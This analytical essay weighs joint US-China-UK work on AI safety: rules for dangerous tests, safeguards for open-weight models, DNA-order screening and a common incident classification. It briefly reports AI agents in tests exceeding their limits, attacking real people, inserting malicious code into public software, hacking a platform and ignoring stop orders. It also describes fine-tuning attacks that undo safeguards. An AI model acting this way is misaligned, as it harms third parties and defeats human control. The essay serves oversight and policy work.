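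A short set of shared rules for running dangerous tests would be useful. AISI's July report already contains most of them: close the internet connection unless the test needs it, tell the agent its limits, check that the task has a legitimate solution, and watch runs as they happen. Sharing these rules would reveal nothing about hacking. A laboratory in any of the three countries that followed them would also protect people in the other two.

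A second product, a shared set of scenarios for measuring whether agents are *inclined* to attack, would be harder to produce. The British team could contribute its 100 simulated challenges. Shanghai AI Laboratory's PACEbench measures only ability, but the design of the laboratory's self-replication study could also work for hacking. Each country could run the scenarios on its own models and share only the attack rates. But if the scenarios circulated widely, developers could train on them, and a low rate would then be weak evidence that a model is not inclined to attack.

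The most serious objection is that an agreement that some attacks are accidents by AI agents would let a government caught hacking blame an agent. Logs of the agent's instructions might settle the matter, but no intelligence service would hand over its logs, so a refusal would prove nothing. Rules for laboratories avoid this problem because, unlike a promise to forgive accidents, they apply before anything has gone wrong.

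### Safeguards for open-weight models

The Singapore and London texts agree most closely on filtering training data, which both rank at or near the top of the few defences available for open models. The Singapore contributors call it the hardest safeguard to remove after release. The London signatories are more cautious. They expect it to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge while researchers look for better defences, and they want developers to publish the code for their filters.

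The three countries could jointly develop a standard attack for testing safeguards. Suppose two models both score 25 per cent on a four-choice test of dangerous knowledge, which is what guessing would give. After testers retrain them on ten examples, one scores 55 per cent and the other 26, because the first model's developer had only hidden the knowledge, while the second's had kept it out of the model. Publishing only the scores from before retraining would make the two look equally safe. An agreed series of attacks, with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, would show how much retraining it takes to undo each safeguard.

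Sharing the filters themselves is riskier. A filter that recognises dangerous biology well can also be used to find it, so governments would be most reluctant to publish the best versions. Filters for child sexual abuse material would be a sensible trial. The Singapore contributors regard the science in that area as fairly mature and say the main constraint is getting developers to standardise and adopt it.

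Some companies train on the answers of another model, which is called distillation. A company that does this and removes weapons research from its web data has to filter those answers too, or its model can learn the same knowledge from them. A joint project on filtering would therefore have to ask developers where their training data came from, at a time when Washington is accusing several of them of copying.

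A common rule on release would restrict Chinese firms most, because they are the main publishers of strong open models. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that might restrict its ability to catch up, and it would probably see the London proposal to delay open releases as one of them. An agreed attack test is much more likely to win support because it does not specify what a company must do with the result.

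### Detecting biological misuse

Official statements already cover AI misuse in general terms. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. But detecting misuse by a small group is difficult even for one country, for reasons of arithmetic.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom want to make a biological weapon. A monitoring system that catches 99 per cent of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about ten dangerous people and 100,000 innocent ones. Only about one flagged user in 10,000 would be a real threat, and no police force could investigate them all. Adding a second, independent signal would greatly shorten the list. If one in 10,000 of the innocent users also placed a suspicious order for DNA, combining the two signals would leave about ten innocent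 people, along with the dangerous ones who had placed orders.

Combining signals requires passing information about named people between companies, and perhaps between countries. American companies are unlikely to send Chinese police a list of users who ask about viruses, and Chinese companies are unlikely to send one to the FBI. Developers cannot monitor how people use open-weight models, so the only signal left in those cases may be the order for materials.

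The best joint product is therefore a common minimum standard for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which the London signatories call an immediate priority. A customer refused in one country can try another, so screening is only as effective as that of the least careful supplier. Suppliers can apply a standard without exchanging customers' names. But the standard lies outside AI, and it depends more on biosecurity officials and DNA companies than on Shanghai AI Laboratory or AISI's chatbot testers.

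The AI laboratories could still agree on how to run uplift studies. Both sides would have to withhold the most dangerous tasks, but shared methods would let them compare the size of the effects they found. British officials may resist even shared methods, because AISI already keeps much of its biological work secret. Governments would also have to reconcile the different definitions of "non-state" before signing an agreement.

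### A common classification of incidents

The September agreement created a channel, but the two countries did not agree on a description of what should go through it. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that contact points, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks such a system requires only that the two countries accept they share weaknesses, not that they trust each other. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had also discussed early warnings of potential threats.

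The table shows how far apart two readings of "incident" can be. The last two events are invented.

| Event | Did a person order it? | Did the system exceed its limits? | A threat to national security? | An "AI-related incident"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in AISI's July test act against real people | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
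| A gang uses an open model to shut down a hospital | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| An unlabelled AI video shows a leader resigning | Yes | No | The two governments might disagree | Yes |

The false video is the hardest case. Since *anquan* includes content security, a Chinese official could reasonably report such a video through the channel. An American official who accepted the report might seem to be helping with censorship. A workable scheme would exclude political content or put it in a category that requires no response.

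Severity is just as hard to measure. TC260 grades risks partly by how many people a system reaches, and a test agent in a closed laboratory reaches nobody. AISI found no harm from its July incident, so a scale based on users or damage would rate it near zero, although an agent had tried to put malicious code into public software. The scale needs a separate measure of how much control people had lost, which could record whether the system exceeded its limits, whether it was still running and who could stop it. Nuclear regulators have long rated near misses as well as accidents.

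The classification would not guarantee that anyone used the channel. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told them that the private sector was missing from the plan. This matters because companies usually have the evidence before governments do. OpenAI, for example, would have to tell Washington before Washington could tell Beijing, and a company that expects lawsuits has reasons to wait.

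ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Officials could use that memorandum as a rough model for the AI classification, setting out in a short document who calls whom and about what. The classification needs little new science, and it is the only one of the five candidates that both governments have already agreed to in outline. Britain, which has published one of the most detailed incident reports so far, is not a party to the channel.

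### Leaks and cover

The case for joint work is that a failure in one country can hurt people in another. The Singapore contributors compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison is helpful for incidents and testing rules but fits alignment research less well, because better alignment also makes a better product. The contributors partly acknowledge this by limiting their claim to work outside "areas of sensitive intellectual property".

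Critics worry that cooperation will leak capability. The risk depends on what countries share. Definitions and testing rules reveal very little. Results reveal more, because they show where a country's models are weak. Test questions about pathogens, unpublished software flaws and the tools that elicit a model's best hacking performance could all help an attacker directly. By this measure, sharing the stopping test and the incident scale would carry little risk, while sharing a joint set of cyber scenarios would carry a lot.

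The distillation accusations make the worry more concrete. American officials who believe that Chinese firms are copying American models with their government's knowledge will ask why Washington should offer them anything more. However, distillation requires large amounts of a model's output, and sharing a testing procedure provides none. This argument does not apply to giving Chinese laboratories privileged access to closed American models, even for safety testing, which has little chance of acceptance while the dispute lasts.

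Chinese officials have similar grounds for suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also shows Beijing that the American side regards the talks partly as intelligence gathering. CAISI's reports on how easily attackers can hijack Chinese models, published alongside remarks about American dominance, will not have reassured officials in Shanghai.

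The other objection is that joint work lets a company or government appear cooperative by attending meetings and signing statements while it carries on as before. Chinese companies, for example, signed the Seoul pledges and did not fulfil them. Harjani expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage whatever happens to the alert system.

Refusing to cooperate would not make the companies behave better, so the sensible response is to choose joint work whose results could show that a company has fallen short. A published table of how often each model ignored an order to stop could embarrass several firms, whereas a declaration that AI should stay under human control could not. The firms may resist the table for that reason. The German Marshall Fund's position that expectations should be low but not absent seems right, because small technical products are easier to check than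 large promises.

A joint agenda also needs a host. The institutes' network doesn't include China, the new incident channel doesn't include Britain, and the World AI Cooperation Organization has no major Western democracy among its members. The Singapore meetings have so far brought together Chinese laboratories, British officials and American companies, though not the American government. Singapore is therefore the easiest place to begin a shared stopping test, if a government will pay for the trials between annual meetings.
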